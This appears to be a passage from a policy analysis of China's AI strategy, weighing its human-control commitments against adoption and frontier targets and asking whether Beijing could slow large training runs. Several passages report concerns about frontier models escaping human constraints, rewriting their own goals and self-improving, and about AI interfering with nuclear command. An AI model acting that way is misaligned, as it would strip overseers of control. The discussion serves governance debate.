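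Xi and Trump met again in November in Shenzhen, where China hosted the summit of Asia-Pacific economies. Afterwards Trump spoke of "joint guardrails". The phrase is Trump's and closely resembles the language from May, so it is better evidence of what he thought the two countries were doing than of a new commitment by Xi. By early December the status of both September projects was unclear. Kanchwala reports that Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting on them in Shenzhen.

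### "Development is paramount"

On 30 November Amodei and Altman published new essays on the subject. Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had delayed training its next frontier model by at least six weeks, until January 2027. He also proposed limiting the speed of recursive self-improvement (the process behind an intelligence explosion) and requiring companies to wait 60 to 90 days before deploying new capabilities. Altman said that OpenAI had also slowed its internal work, "at a real competitive cost".

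Two days later, several of China's leading AI experts discussed these ideas at a forum at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. "Development is paramount," said Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national advisory committee on AI strategy. He said China should not restrict AI "simply because of one concern or another" (Faisal), and that regulators should focus on making systems trustworthy.

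This is the clearest Chinese objection to slowing down itself, and Gao's argument did not rely on chips or American motives. Yet he allowed an exception for systems that can exceed their original design limits or rewrite their own goals. Regulators could apply this exception so narrowly that it covered only a runaway system nobody had yet built. They could also apply it to much of frontier development, because companies already use models to help build their successors, and the panellists agreed that the industry was already dealing with recursive self-improvement.

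Gao's exception would also be difficult to apply in practice, because a regulator would have to recognise such a system before it became dangerous. Xue Lan, who heads Tsinghua's institute for international AI governance and chaired the discussion, warned that the companies themselves may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits they set for it. If he is right, a rule that restrains only systems that cross their limits may take effect after they have crossed them. Amodei's speed limit avoids this problem because it applies to the whole process, but it would also delay many harmless systems.

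Gong Ke, who leads a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, objected that evidence and market forces should set the pace, not powerful people with vested interests. He compared AI to civil aviation, in which companies keep innovating under strict safety rules, and called for compulsory reporting of accidents. The comparison supports his case less than it appears to, because aviation regulators normally certify a new type of airliner before it carries passengers and can ground a whole fleet after a crash. A similar system for frontier models would let officials delay or stop them, a power officials largely lack under China's current rules.

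Gong firmly opposed letting company chiefs set the pace of AI development, but he supported shared safety rules. He also wanted the United States and China to agree on which AI accidents they must report to each other.

### Slowing, American terms or chip controls?

The speakers differed greatly in authority. A minister or official spokesperson can state government policy, but a newspaper or adviser can only suggest what officials may be thinking.

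| Speaker, from most to least authoritative | Position | Objection it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Xi, July to November | Opposed stretching national security; agreed to an AI dialogue | Chip controls |
| Chen Yixin, 13 September | Foreign technology controls are one of six AI risks | Chip controls |
| Commerce ministry, 9 September | Accused the US of seeking a computing monopoly; open to talks between equals | Chip controls, American terms |
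| Foreign ministry, 14 September | Criticised threat narratives and confrontation | American terms |
| Qiushi, mid-November | An intelligence explosion could threaten human survival | None |
| Global Times editorial, 13 September | Called Amodei's plan a "Cold War playbook" | Chip controls, American terms |
| Gao Wen, 2 December | "Development is paramount" | Slowing as such |
| Zeng Yi, January | Argued for going slowly | None |

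The objection to chip controls is the oldest and has the strongest official backing. China has opposed the controls since 2022 and would have done so even if nobody had proposed a slowdown. Because Amodei included them in his plan, Chinese officials could attack the plan without discussing whether frontier development was too fast.

Official statements are also evidence, though less direct, that China objected to American terms. Guo criticised confrontation, and the commerce ministry made equality a condition for talks. The agreement in Washington fits this reading because the two leaders accepted a joint process, whereas Amodei had proposed that the United States first secure a wider lead.

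Advisers and commentators have objected to slowing as such, but the ministries have not done so in their statements. Their silence does not mean they approve of a slowdown, and the government clearly favours faster progress in AI in its plans. Gao, who advises the state on AI strategy, is also unlikely to contradict the leadership in public on a sensitive diplomatic subject. But the same reasoning applies to Zeng, whose argument for going slowly appeared in the Party's own newspaper, so officials apparently found both views acceptable.

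Trump's opposition to a slowdown spared Beijing from choosing between faster AI development and its calls for caution. If Washington offered to limit frontier development equally in both countries, without new chip controls, China could no longer respond by criticising containment. Its reply would be much better evidence of whether the leadership agrees with Gao.

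## Do the two policies contradict each other?

Observers disagree about whether the two policies conflict. Some think Beijing is increasing the dangers it warns about. Chinese officials reply that they are calling for control of AI and have never called for slower development. Many foreign analysts also see no conflict, because they think China cares more about putting AI into wide use than about having the most capable model. Others doubt that China has a single policy, since different agencies pursue different goals.

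Part of the disagreement is about what "contradict" means. Two policies contradict each other in the strict sense only if nobody could carry out both, as when a city promises to ban cars and also to double car journeys. Here, a specific domestic target would have to make a safety commitment impossible to keep, so describing one way of meeting both is enough to show that they don't contradict each other. If the target only makes the commitment harder or more expensive to keep, the two are in tension. A city that promises cleaner air and more car journeys has a tension of this kind, which electric cars might ease.

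China's motives don't determine whether its two policies contradict each other. Lim (2026), in *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms*, argues that Beijing wants an equal role in setting international AI standards. If so, China has a selfish reason to call for caution, but it could still do everything it asks of others. Even a sincere government could adopt a target that defeats its own safety policy.

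### Acceleration raises the risks that China names

News reports often imply that the two policies conflict. In September, for example, Rao contrasted Beijing's warnings with its refusal to slow down. The Chinese scientists who signed the 2025 open letter against superintelligence come close to the same view, as does Zeng Yi in the People's Daily, but they were addressing all developers and did not accuse their own government of inconsistency.

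The best premises for the argument come from the Party itself. The *Qiushi* article of 16 November says that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, that existing evaluations cannot easily predict what advanced agents will be able to do, and that the technology keeps developing faster than its governance. *Qiushi*'s website repeated the passage about a threat to human survival eleven days later, so the editors evidently stood by it. If the description is right, each step that speeds up AI development widens the gap between what AI can do and what people can check.

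China's acceleration also gives American developers a reason to ignore its calls for caution. Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, describes an argument he often hears from Americans, that the United States should slow down before it loses control of AI but cannot do so unless China does, and China won't. Matt Sheehan told him that this prisoner's dilemma is real. In such a dilemma, both sides would be better off slowing down together than racing, but each fears being the only one to slow down.

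This argument shows a tension, but China could increase some AI risks without breaking its promises. It has promised to keep AI under human control, but it has not promised to minimize every AI risk. Regulators can also deal with many of the named dangers, such as deepfakes and data theft, while the use of AI grows, just as a government can require seat belts while it builds more roads.

Acceleration is even part of the remedy for one of the dangers China warns about, a widening divide between countries. *Qiushi* cites World Bank figures showing that a few developed countries have 87% of large models and 91% of the industry's venture capital. Cheap Chinese models that anyone can download narrow that divide. The case for a contradiction therefore depends on the danger of losing control of AI, and on whether control is possible at the speed China wants.

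### Control without slowness

China's official position is that the two policies are compatible, which Xi illustrates with the image of a horse that runs both fast and steadily. The state broadcaster CCTV (2026) explained in *面对AI时代之问 习近平以三喻作答* that "fast" means development and "steady" means safety, and that China can neglect neither. In this metaphor, markets and incentives provide the speed, while laws, technical rules and ethical norms are the reins. Xinhua's commentary on the speech also treated Xi's proposals on innovation and safety as parts of one system that support each other.

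There is a good argument that the two policies are compatible. Control depends on how people build and supervise a system, while pace is how soon the next system arrives. A fast train with good brakes and signals can be safer than a slow one without them. China has also been consistent in what it asks for. In *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (2026), Channing Lee of the American think tank SCSP notes that Xi again said people must keep AI under human control during his September visit to Washington, and that neither government agreed to slow anything down. She thinks Americans debate safety against speed, whereas the main Chinese debate is about control against speed. By control she mostly means the Party's command over information, data and social order.

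The state's control over networks and people may make officials overconfident about controlling AI itself. In The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026), Lily Kuo suggests that Beijing could respond to a rogue AI by shutting it down, cutting off the internet and detaining those responsible. The Chinese state could probably do this to a service running in a Chinese data centre, but it could not shut down a copy on a server in another country.

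This limit matters because China's best models are open-weight. Zhou Li (2026), in *从技术变革到全球治理*, an essay for a Beijing reading club, lists three from the summer of 2026: Moonshot's Kimi K3, DeepSeek's V4 Pro and Zhipu's GLM-5.3. He reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 on a test of finding software vulnerabilities, the best result in the world, ahead of GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos 5. According to *Qiushi*, criminals used AI in 2026 to attack water and electricity systems in several cities. Chinese regulators cannot stop a foreign attacker who has already downloaded a model that is good at finding vulnerabilities.

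Controlling an AI system requires knowing what it can do, even if the model stays in China. Suppose a developer finishes a new generation of models every six months, and testers, working on one generation at a time, need nine months to understand each. After three years the developer has finished six generations and the testers have understood three. After six years the figures are twelve and seven, so the backlog has grown from three generations to five. The backlog stops growing if the testers learn to finish in six months, or if the developer waits nine months between generations.

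*Qiushi* calls for quicker research on trustworthy AI, risk detection and ways to trace software flaws, so that innovation and risk control advance together. Researchers at the Shanghai AI Laboratory propose a similar principle, the AI-45° Law. It holds that a developer should move along the diagonal of a graph with capability on one axis and safety on the other. If capability gets ahead, the developer can return to the diagonal by improving safety or by holding capability back. Official Chinese texts call for improving safety but don't mention holding capability back.

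Leaving it out is reasonable only if safety work can catch up. More money and staff would speed up some of that work, but *Qiushi* itself complains that countries often need years to agree on a single technical standard.

Zhipu has accepted the other half of the principle, at least on paper. It was the only Chinese company among the original signatories of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in 2024. The signatories promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its severe risks below thresholds they had set. Other Chinese companies later joined a domestic safety pledge, and DeepSeek reportedly tests its models for frontier risks without publishing the results, according to Lee.

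Chinese developers may also be counting on others to solve the problem. Martin Chorzempa told Thompson that Chinese laboratories see themselves as fast followers who can use American work on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) and security. This could work for a laboratory that is a year behind, if the Americans succeed and share their methods. But Zhou says the gap is steadily narrowing, which leaves Chinese laboratories less time to learn from the leaders' mistakes, and would leave them none if they caught up.

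China's statements are therefore consistent with each other, and its position works reasonably well for ordinary products that regulators can test and switch off. For the most advanced models, the position depends on checks that, according to *Qiushi*, do not yet exist. If those checks cannot catch up, anyone who insists on control must also accept slower development.

### Adoption or frontier leadership?

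The two policies would also be compatible if China were not really racing at the frontier. Kyle Chan makes this case in Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, arguing that Chinese companies compete mainly on efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in physical products such as cars and robots. The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025) calls the idea of a race to AGI between the US and China powerful but misleading. Sheehan told Thompson that Xi sees AI as helping a huge number of industries, whereas Americans interpret every development as a sign of how close AGI is.

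In *China's AI Strategy*, Di Dongsheng of Renmin University in Beijing compared American developers to Daoists seeking immortality, who expect a large model to attain enlightenment one day. Di, who often meets Chinese officials, likened Chinese AI to an experienced craftsman who keeps improving at particular jobs. Di also suspects that superintelligence may never arrive.

If these writers are right, China can be cautious without giving up much. Factories, hospitals and government offices need models that are good, reliable and inexpensive, and today's models already meet much of that need. China could press ahead with AI+ and let others take the risks of building something far more powerful. The official adoption targets fit this reading well.

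Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* makes the strongest case against it. In this account, the Party wants frontier breakthroughs so that no foreign power controls general AI, and wide deployment so that AI brings in money and political support, and it expects each to help the other. The article, published before the five-year plan, traces general AI from the national AI plan of 2017 through local programmes to the AI+ initiative.

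Jamestown's evidence about AGI varies in quality. The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, founded in 2020 with support from the city and two national ministries, has the task of building agents with people's core cognitive abilities, which is clearly research on human-like AI. But Jamestown also counts a 2023 contest in Ulanqab for "general AI" applications, which drew more than 120 companies and was linked to a centre for bringing AI into industry. The contest looks more like AI adoption, and it is evidence about AGI only if *tongyong* means "general" in the American sense.

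Jamestown also expected stricter targets for compute, model capability and the use of agents. By late 2026 the government had set targets for compute and agents but not for capability, and the five-year plan promised only to "explore" paths to general AI. The official texts therefore support a position between the two readings, in which the government encourages frontier work but measures adoption.

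The laboratories are less restrained. According to a leaked transcript of a May 2026 investor meeting, described by Thompson, DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng is committed to AGI in private as well as in public. Moonshot also says AGI is its goal. According to jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs thinks Chinese companies now take AGI seriously but not superintelligence. This might explain why they talk about self-improvement so calmly. Chorzempa believes the laboratories are serious about AGI and self-improvement, but admits that he is an outlier among analysts.

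Chinese companies' models are also close to the frontier. Kimi K3, released in July 2026 with 2.8 trillion parameters, came fourth among 189 models in a ranking by the testing company Artificial Analysis, according to Zhou. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, with about 1.6 trillion parameters, followed in August and came close to the best closed models on programming tests. A country that needed only adequate models would have little reason to produce several of this size within two months. Still, these results don't prove that the companies want to lead, since programmers in ordinary offices also benefit from better models.

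Private ambitions to build AGI are not government policy. Chan treats Liang and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, as exceptions, and a founder may talk about AGI to attract staff and investors. But the government need not share these ambitions to be responsible for their results. It has let these companies buy foreign chips for training, and it asks for faster breakthroughs in core technology. Nothing in its adoption policy requires them to stop improving their models once they are good enough to use.

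The restraint may be partly forced, since Chinese companies are short of advanced chips and, as Chan notes, have less money than the four American technology companies that had announced $650 billion of AI spending for 2026. If so, better Chinese chips would weaken both the restraint and the argument that the two policies are consistent.

The line between adoption and the frontier may also be less clear than both camps assume. In ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab describes Chinese researchers who think human-level intelligence has to learn from the physical world. They expect it to emerge slowly, through robots, rather than in a sudden burst of AI writing better AI. On this theory, robots in a car factory are both useful products and part of the research, because what they learn goes back into the next model. Adoption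 would then be China's own route to AGI. That route would probably be slower, which might give regulators more time, but China could not speed up adoption without also advancing the frontier.

China's success at adoption is also uncertain. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* finds that survey results conflict on which country uses AI more. In a July 2024 survey, 83% of Chinese organisations said they used generative AI, compared with 65% of American ones, but other surveys found higher use in the United States. Adoption can still be China's priority, since governments often pursue goals they have not yet achieved.

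### Many agencies, one Party

Perhaps the texts should not be expected to agree, because they come from different parts of a large state. Lee puts the Ministry of State Security and the internet regulator on the side of control, and the planning agency and the industry ministry on the side of speed. Local officials have their own reasons to build. A smaller community, including the Shanghai AI Laboratory and some university researchers, worries about frontier risks. On this view, a diplomat who asks the world for caution and a planner who sets an adoption target are each doing their job. Other governments have similar divisions, and few people would call them contradictions.

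The same divisions appear in China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), whose name includes both goals. CnAISDA is a coalition of existing organisations. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* explains that this structure spared the government from choosing among institutions with competing claims, and describes the coalition's resources as limited.

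But Lee points out that every institution ultimately answers to the same Party centre. The two sides also work together, as they did on the 2026 opinions on agents. Above all, Xi and the State Council have each paired the two goals in a single text, which rivalry between agencies can't explain.

Rivalry does help explain which goal prevails when officials have to choose. Lee judges that the people who study frontier risks have far less authority than the security and industrial bureaucracies. She adds that Chinese developers usually worry more about politically sensitive answers, which can put the whole business at risk, than about a future capability threshold. The armed forces do not seem to press for caution either, because Lee finds little support for restraint in their public doctrine. China therefore has a common policy at the top, but the agencies that promote adoption and political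 control are stronger than those that promote caution at the frontier.

### Three pairs of texts

A strict test compares one safety commitment with one target at a time.

| Safety commitment | Domestic target | Can China meet both? |
|---|---|---|
| AI always under human control (Xi, July 2026) | Over 90% penetration of smart devices and agents by 2030 (State Council) | Yes, if control means being able to stop an agent |
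| Safety and regulatory framework basically complete by 2030 (Chongqing) | Over 90% adoption by 2030 (Chongqing) | Yes, but adoption may come first |
| Developers ensure human control (Initiative, 2023) | AI industry among the world's most capable by 2027 (eight agencies) | Only if safety checks keep up or "among" leaves enough room |

Whether the two policies conflict over agents depends on what human control means. If a company runs 1,000 agents and each makes 500 decisions a day, a person who checks one decision a minute for eight hours gets through 480, so the company would need more than 1,000 people to check them all. If human control required a person to approve each decision, mass adoption would make that control impossible, or at least pointless. But Chinese regulators ask only that users keep the final say and that developers can step in when an agent misbehaves, which is possible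 with many agents at once. The policies therefore don't contradict each other here, because China could reach 90% adoption with limited agents that stop when told.

As Arcesati argues, the adoption target is also only a signal, so the government could accept missing it if controls were not ready. The practical danger is that officials will loosen what they count as control to meet the target.

The city of Chongqing put both goals into one plan, and its targets are compatible. 重庆市人民政府's *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (2026) sets three targets for 2030: more than 90% adoption of smart devices and agents, a core smart economy of more than 250 billion yuan, and a safety and regulatory framework that is "basically complete".

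The order of the two goals is a problem, though. The State Council wants 70% penetration nationally by 2027. If Chongqing keeps to that schedule, most of its adoption will happen up to three years before the safety framework is due. The goals are also unequal in practice, because adoption has a numerical target while the framework only has to be "basically complete". Officials running late could more easily declare the framework finished than overstate adoption by millions of users. A 2027 deadline for the framework would remove much of this tension without lowering the adoption target.

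The two policies come closest to contradicting each other where China commits to human control of AI but also wants to rank among the most capable countries. If American companies keep releasing stronger models, China has to keep training stronger ones to hold its place, whether or not anyone can verify that they will stay under human control. A developer that cannot tell whether it would control its next model would then have to either train it without that assurance or fall behind.

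Still, the conflict would disappear if safety methods caught up or if the leading countries slowed down together. The wording of the 2027 goal also leaves some room, because a country can be "among" the leaders without being first. With a model already in fourth place in mid-2026, China could perhaps delay one risky generation by several months and still meet the goal, but it could not do this repeatedly while its competitors kept moving.

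## Could China slow frontier development if it chose to?

Beijing could probably slow China's largest training runs within months, although no current rule expressly lets regulators stop one. It controls much of what a run depends on, and it has halted or shrunk whole industries before. It is harder to judge whether Beijing would want to. A country that is behind has good reasons to refuse a pause, but some kinds of limit would favour it.

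### How the state could reach a training run

A frontier training run needs a large data center with power, tens of thousands of chips, money, a skilled team and eventually a way to sell the resulting model. Chinese officials have some influence over each of these.

Chinese officials can delay new data centres. In September 2026 the local government in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, announced that a building on Huawei's campus there had passed its "completion acceptance filing", a step towards opening. Epoch AI expects the building to start operating in December and raise the campus's computing capacity from about 81,000 to 104,000 H100-equivalents. By withholding that approval, officials could have held back about a fifth of the expanded capacity. But this would not affect buildings already in use, and a building permit does not control what the chips inside are used for. The state grid companies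 could cut off the power, but this would also stop the work of ordinary customers.

Officials can also ration chips, as they already do with Nvidia's H200. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) summarises a Reuters report that several large internet companies have each received about 10,000. Running at 35% of their peak speed, 10,000 H200s would perform about 3 × 10²³ operations a day. They could train the 100-billion-parameter model described earlier in about 20 days, but a training run of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's law, would take about 11 months. With ten times as many chips, it would take about a month. Rationing therefore limits the size of a training run without requiring anyone to inspect the model.

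Restricting state finance would work more slowly. *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030* (Hart, 2026) puts planned investment in computing at $532 billion over five years. The government could attach conditions to its share of that money, or tell state banks to stop lending for large training clusters. This would hurt specialised AI companies more than Alibaba or Tencent, which have other businesses to pay for their models. China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, so many of them probably depend on investors.

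The filing requirement is the weakest of these tools because it does not cover models used only inside a company. If the internet regulator stopped accepting new filings, a developer could keep training its model, but it would earn less from it and might not be able to afford the next one.

The most direct method is to instruct the developers. Only a few Chinese companies can afford frontier training, and officials have already told some of them which chips to buy. Officials would also have few sites to watch. Epoch AI's list of more than 60 very large AI data centres, some still under construction, includes only three in China, though it may miss some Chinese sites (Liang, 2026, *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*). In The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026), Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia argues that Beijing's authority over infrastructure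 and business may leave it better placed than Washington to respond to an AI disaster, while Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment doubts that either government is ready for a real loss of control.

An instruction would also reach computing power that the other tools miss. ChinaTalk counted the chips available to Chinese users by source and arrived at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million:

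| Source of compute | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Chips bought legally from abroad | 460,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 |
| Chinese chips | 904,000 |
| Chips rented in other countries | 1,026,000 |

Just over half of the total is smuggled or abroad, so Chinese building permits and import approvals have little effect on it. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use the rented chips for large-scale training, because long distances cause delays. But a training run can take place entirely inside one foreign data centre, so distance may matter less than ChinaTalk suggests. A company ordered to stop would at least know where all its own chips were.

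Officials would still have to define what they were stopping. Developers could split a large training run into several smaller ones, or improve an existing model by training it further. If they also made their methods more efficient, a limit on chips or operations would restrain them less each year.

### What happened when Beijing halted other industries

The freeze on new video games shows what halting filings might do. A game needs a licence from the publishing regulator before it can earn money in China. The regulator approved a batch in July 2021 and then no more until April 2022. During the freeze it also limited children to three hours of online games a week, because the government blamed games for addiction. The state-run Securities Daily reported that about 14,000 game-related companies closed in the second half of 2021. The industry's revenue fell by about 10% in 2022, partly because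 the economy was weak.

The regulator resumed approvals without explaining why, while the government was trying to revive growth. It licensed more than a thousand games in 2023, about twice as many as the year before. Studios could develop new games throughout the freeze, and companies could keep selling old ones. A freeze on AI filings would probably not stop development either, since it would delay releases and hurt small companies while the richest developers kept training models.

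The action against internet platforms is a better precedent for direct instruction. In November 2020 regulators halted a share sale of about $37 billion by the financial company Ant Group, two days before trading was due to begin. They fined Ant's affiliate Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan the following April, and in July 2021 they ordered app stores to remove the ride-hailing app Didi. Chinese technology companies lost more than a trillion dollars in market value.

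Beijing eased the campaign when the economy weakened and the damage to growth became clear. In April 2022 the Politburo promised to finish the "rectification" of the platforms and support their healthy development. Didi's app returned in January 2023, and that July officials fined Ant 7.1 billion yuan and announced that the platforms had fixed most of the problems. The campaign showed that Beijing could make its most powerful private companies change course within days, but its concerns were market power, financial risk and data.

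Gene editing is the only one of the three cases where the main limit has lasted. In November 2018 the scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. Within days the science ministry ordered a halt to his work, and at the end of 2019 a court sentenced him to three years in prison. Health ministry rules had barred such experiments since 2003, but the penalties were weak. Since March 2021 the criminal law has allowed up to seven years in prison for implanting an edited human embryo. Researchers may still edit cells in the laboratory and develop treatments that make genetic changes patients do not pass on to their children.

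China gave up little by banning gene-edited babies, because no large industry depended on them and most other countries also opposed them. The ban also covers an act that a court can recognise. Frontier AI training, by contrast, is central to an industry that Beijing wants to expand, and there is no agreement on the point at which it becomes dangerous.

The closest technical parallel is China's ban on Bitcoin mining, which, like AI development, uses buildings full of specialised chips. China had about 46% of the world's mining capacity in April 2021, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance. Officials began closing mines in May, often by cutting their power, and the measured share fell to zero by July. By September it was back above 20%, as miners resumed work in secret. AI developers would find it harder to hide, because a frontier training run needs tens of thousands of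 chips with fast connections between them, while miners can scatter their machines. But officials wanted to eliminate Bitcoin mining, whereas they support AI development.

Given these cases, China cannot convincingly claim that it lacks the power to slow frontier development. They also suggest that a temporary halt is hard to sustain when growth suffers. The pressure to end a halt could be greater in AI than in games. Yu Xiaohui, who heads the state institute CAICT, wrote in the Party journal *Qiushi* in May 2026 that new versions of leading models now arrive in weeks rather than months. At that pace, a halt as long as the games freeze would span many versions.

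### Why the side that is behind may refuse a pause

A pause can help whichever country is ahead when it starts. Chinese commentators raised this objection to the American proposals in September. Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, presented the proposals as a shared American effort to contain China. Su called AI a "core sovereignty capability" that Beijing would not put at risk after years of narrowing the gap. But the effect of an agreement depends on what it limits.

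Consider Horinger, which by Cottier and Bye's estimate has about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2. The comparison covers only these two sites and says nothing about the total capacity of either country. Suppose the two owners could choose among three agreements:

| Agreement | Horinger (H100-equivalents) | Colossus 2 (H100-equivalents) | Effect on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze | 81,000 | 1.13 million | Stays at 14 to 1 |
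| Equal growth, after both double | 162,000 | 2.27 million | Still 14 to 1, but twice as large in chips |
| Cap at Colossus 2's present level | Up to 1.13 million | 1.13 million | Can close completely |

The freeze stops both sides from building, but it makes the smaller site's disadvantage permanent. Equal growth rates keep the ratio between the sites the same, while the absolute gap grows from about 1.05 million H100-equivalents to 2.1 million. The cap restricts only the larger site until the smaller one catches up.

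Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* finds that the world's capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Horinger would have to grow fourteenfold to catch up, which would take a little over two years at that rate, or about seven at the pace Epoch AI projects for the campus up to early 2028. It would also need the equivalent of roughly 1.5 million Ascend 910C chips, and Huawei had sold only 907,000 to all its customers by the end of March 2026. Huawei could therefore accept the cap without giving up anything for years, while SpaceX would have to stop expanding at once, so the American side would have good reason to reject it.

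The result is similar for the two countries, but the size of the gap depends on what one counts.

| What the estimate counts | China | United States | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips by final location, since 2022 | about 10% | 72% | 7 to 1 |
| Chips by owner, end of 2025 | just over 5% | over 70% (five companies alone) | about 14 to 1 |
| Chips that Chinese users can reach | about 14% | at most 86% | at most 6 to 1 |

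The location figures come from Epoch AI's work on chip imports and include the chips China makes itself. The ownership figures come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* and exclude smuggled chips. The last row compares ChinaTalk's 2.8 million with a world total of 20 million and assumes American users have access to the rest. A national cap at the American level would leave China room to grow between sixfold and fourteenfold. The site comparison better indicates who could train the largest single model.

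A freeze may still be better for China than no agreement. The American share of newly acquired compute rose to 78% in the first half of 2026, Yam News reported, using Epoch AI's data. If American capacity multiplied by 3.3 each year, like the world's, and Chinese capacity by 2.5, the official rate for the year to March 2026, a ratio of about 7 to 1 in America's favour would exceed 12 to 1 after two years. If Beijing expected this, it should prefer a freeze today to one in 2028, and perhaps to no freeze at all.

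China's position therefore depends partly on what its leaders expect from their own chip industry. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% in 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory. Chinese officials may be more hopeful, or may care more about models than chips. Yu claims that China's leading companies can match or overtake key technologies within one or two versions. Someone who believes this will think a freeze would stop China just before it catches up.

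A mutual halt would also require trust. If one country cheated, the other would lose ground without knowing it, and the country with more chips could gain more by cheating. Military planners have even less room to compromise. Qi Haotian writes in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a collection from Tsinghua University, that neither country is likely to give up an advantage in military AI on its own initiative. Qi adds that both could "win the race but lose security", because each responds to the other's deployments with more of its own.

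### Obstacles at home

Even a fair agreement would face resistance inside China. The government is counting on AI for growth. In March 2026, the former industry minister Miao Wei described AI development as a competition between countries as well as companies. He wants policy to direct investment and research towards strengthening industry, according to Tracking People's Daily's *Miao Wei Outlines China's Vision for AI Development & Governance* (2026). A slowdown in training would not stop factories from using existing models, but investors might see it as the start of another campaign against technology companies.

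Much of the money has also already been spent. Horinger has cost an estimated $6.4 billion so far, and the total may reach $13.3 billion by early 2028. If its equipment and buildings lost their value evenly over five years, the present site would lose about $3.5 million a day. Its owner could recover some of this by using the chips to answer customers' questions, but not if too many other training chips were switched to the same use at once. Hart also reports that DeepSeek plans to install 160,000 Huawei chips at a new centre in Inner Mongolia, which would give another local government a stake in continued growth.

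Local officials would probably resist quietly, since an order to slow down would leave them with the bills for the centres they have subsidised. They could call a training cluster an industrial computing centre, much as some Bitcoin miners disguised their operations. Beijing would need inspectors whose careers did not depend on local governments.

Even if Chinese companies paused development, foreign developers could keep improving the copies they already have of Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and other strong open-weight Chinese models. The government could still stop Chinese companies from publishing the weights of future models, a much smaller step than stopping them from training those models.

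### When Beijing might slow down anyway

China would probably act fastest if AI threatened the Party's control. Political security is the leadership's first priority, and officials moved against the internet platforms when private companies seemed to be gaining too much power. A model that helped people organise protests, or that its owner could not censor, might provoke the same reaction. But the state might respond by taking over the laboratory that built the model and continuing the research itself, which would give the Party more control without slowing development.

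Job losses are already a concern. Yu describes a few people doing the work of teams of dozens or more by supervising hundreds of agents, and notes that a popular agent app increased public worry about employment in early 2026. In the Tsinghua collection, Sun Chenghao warns of structural unemployment, in which workers' skills no longer match the available jobs. Miao is less worried and compares AI with earlier technologies that took over dirty and dangerous work. If officials came to share Sun's concern, they would be more likely to restrict the use of agents in offices than the training of models in laboratories. They might restrict both if they thought each new model would replace another group of workers.

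A serious accident could change the calculation more quickly. After the Fukushima nuclear disaster in March 2011, China's State Council suspended approvals for new nuclear plants and ordered safety checks on existing ones. It allowed construction to resume in October 2012, under stricter standards and only on the coast. China paused for more than a year and a half even though the accident happened in Japan and nuclear power was a strategic industry it wanted to expand. This is the best precedent for a safety pause in frontier AI, but a foreign reactor accident gave China's competitors no lead in nuclear power, whereas a pause in AI after a foreign accident might let other developers move ahead.

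An accident could be dangerous even if it destroyed nothing. American and Chinese security experts warned in September 2026 that an AI system might interfere with a nuclear command network or launch a military cyberattack. Leaders might have only minutes to decide whether the other government was responsible, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). Such a near miss could push Beijing towards restraint, but it could have the opposite effect if officials mistook it for an attack.

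The remaining possibility is a reciprocal agreement that each side can check. Xi and Joe Biden, then the American president, set a small precedent in November 2024 when they agreed that humans must keep control of nuclear weapons. Sun wants to build on this by identifying the steps in nuclear decisions where AI creates the most danger and agreeing on red lines for them. He considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic. His colleague Xiao Qian proposes joint discussions on testing models and better channels for reporting major incidents. Neither asks for a limit on training, but if the two countries agreed on tests, they could later use the results to decide when a limit should take effect.

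David Daokui Li, a Tsinghua economist and former adviser to China's central bank, goes further. *A Grand Global Collaboration*, which he wrote with Wu, calls for a negotiated framework with minimum safety requirements, "ceilings on the most dangerous forms of autonomous optimization" and real enforcement. Countries would jointly ban the riskiest technologies. The argument rests partly on the claim that AI systems are already conscious and form a society of their own. Few governments are likely to accept that claim, but the proposal for shared ceilings does not depend on it. Faisal reported that Gao Wen, the state adviser who called development "paramount", made an exception for systems that could change their own goals, which fits with the proposed ceilings.

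None of these experts explains how to verify a ceiling. Sun says that verification and lack of trust make arms control between the two countries difficult. Satellite images can help monitor large sites, but Cottier and Bye's 90% range for Horinger is so wide that Huawei could nearly quadruple the computing capacity there and still be within it. Images also cannot show whether the chips are training a new model or serving customers.

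A verifiable agreement would need records of chip sales, meters on power and network traffic, or on-site inspectors. China would have to admit foreigners to sites such as Huawei's flagship campus, and the United States would have to do the same at Colossus 2.
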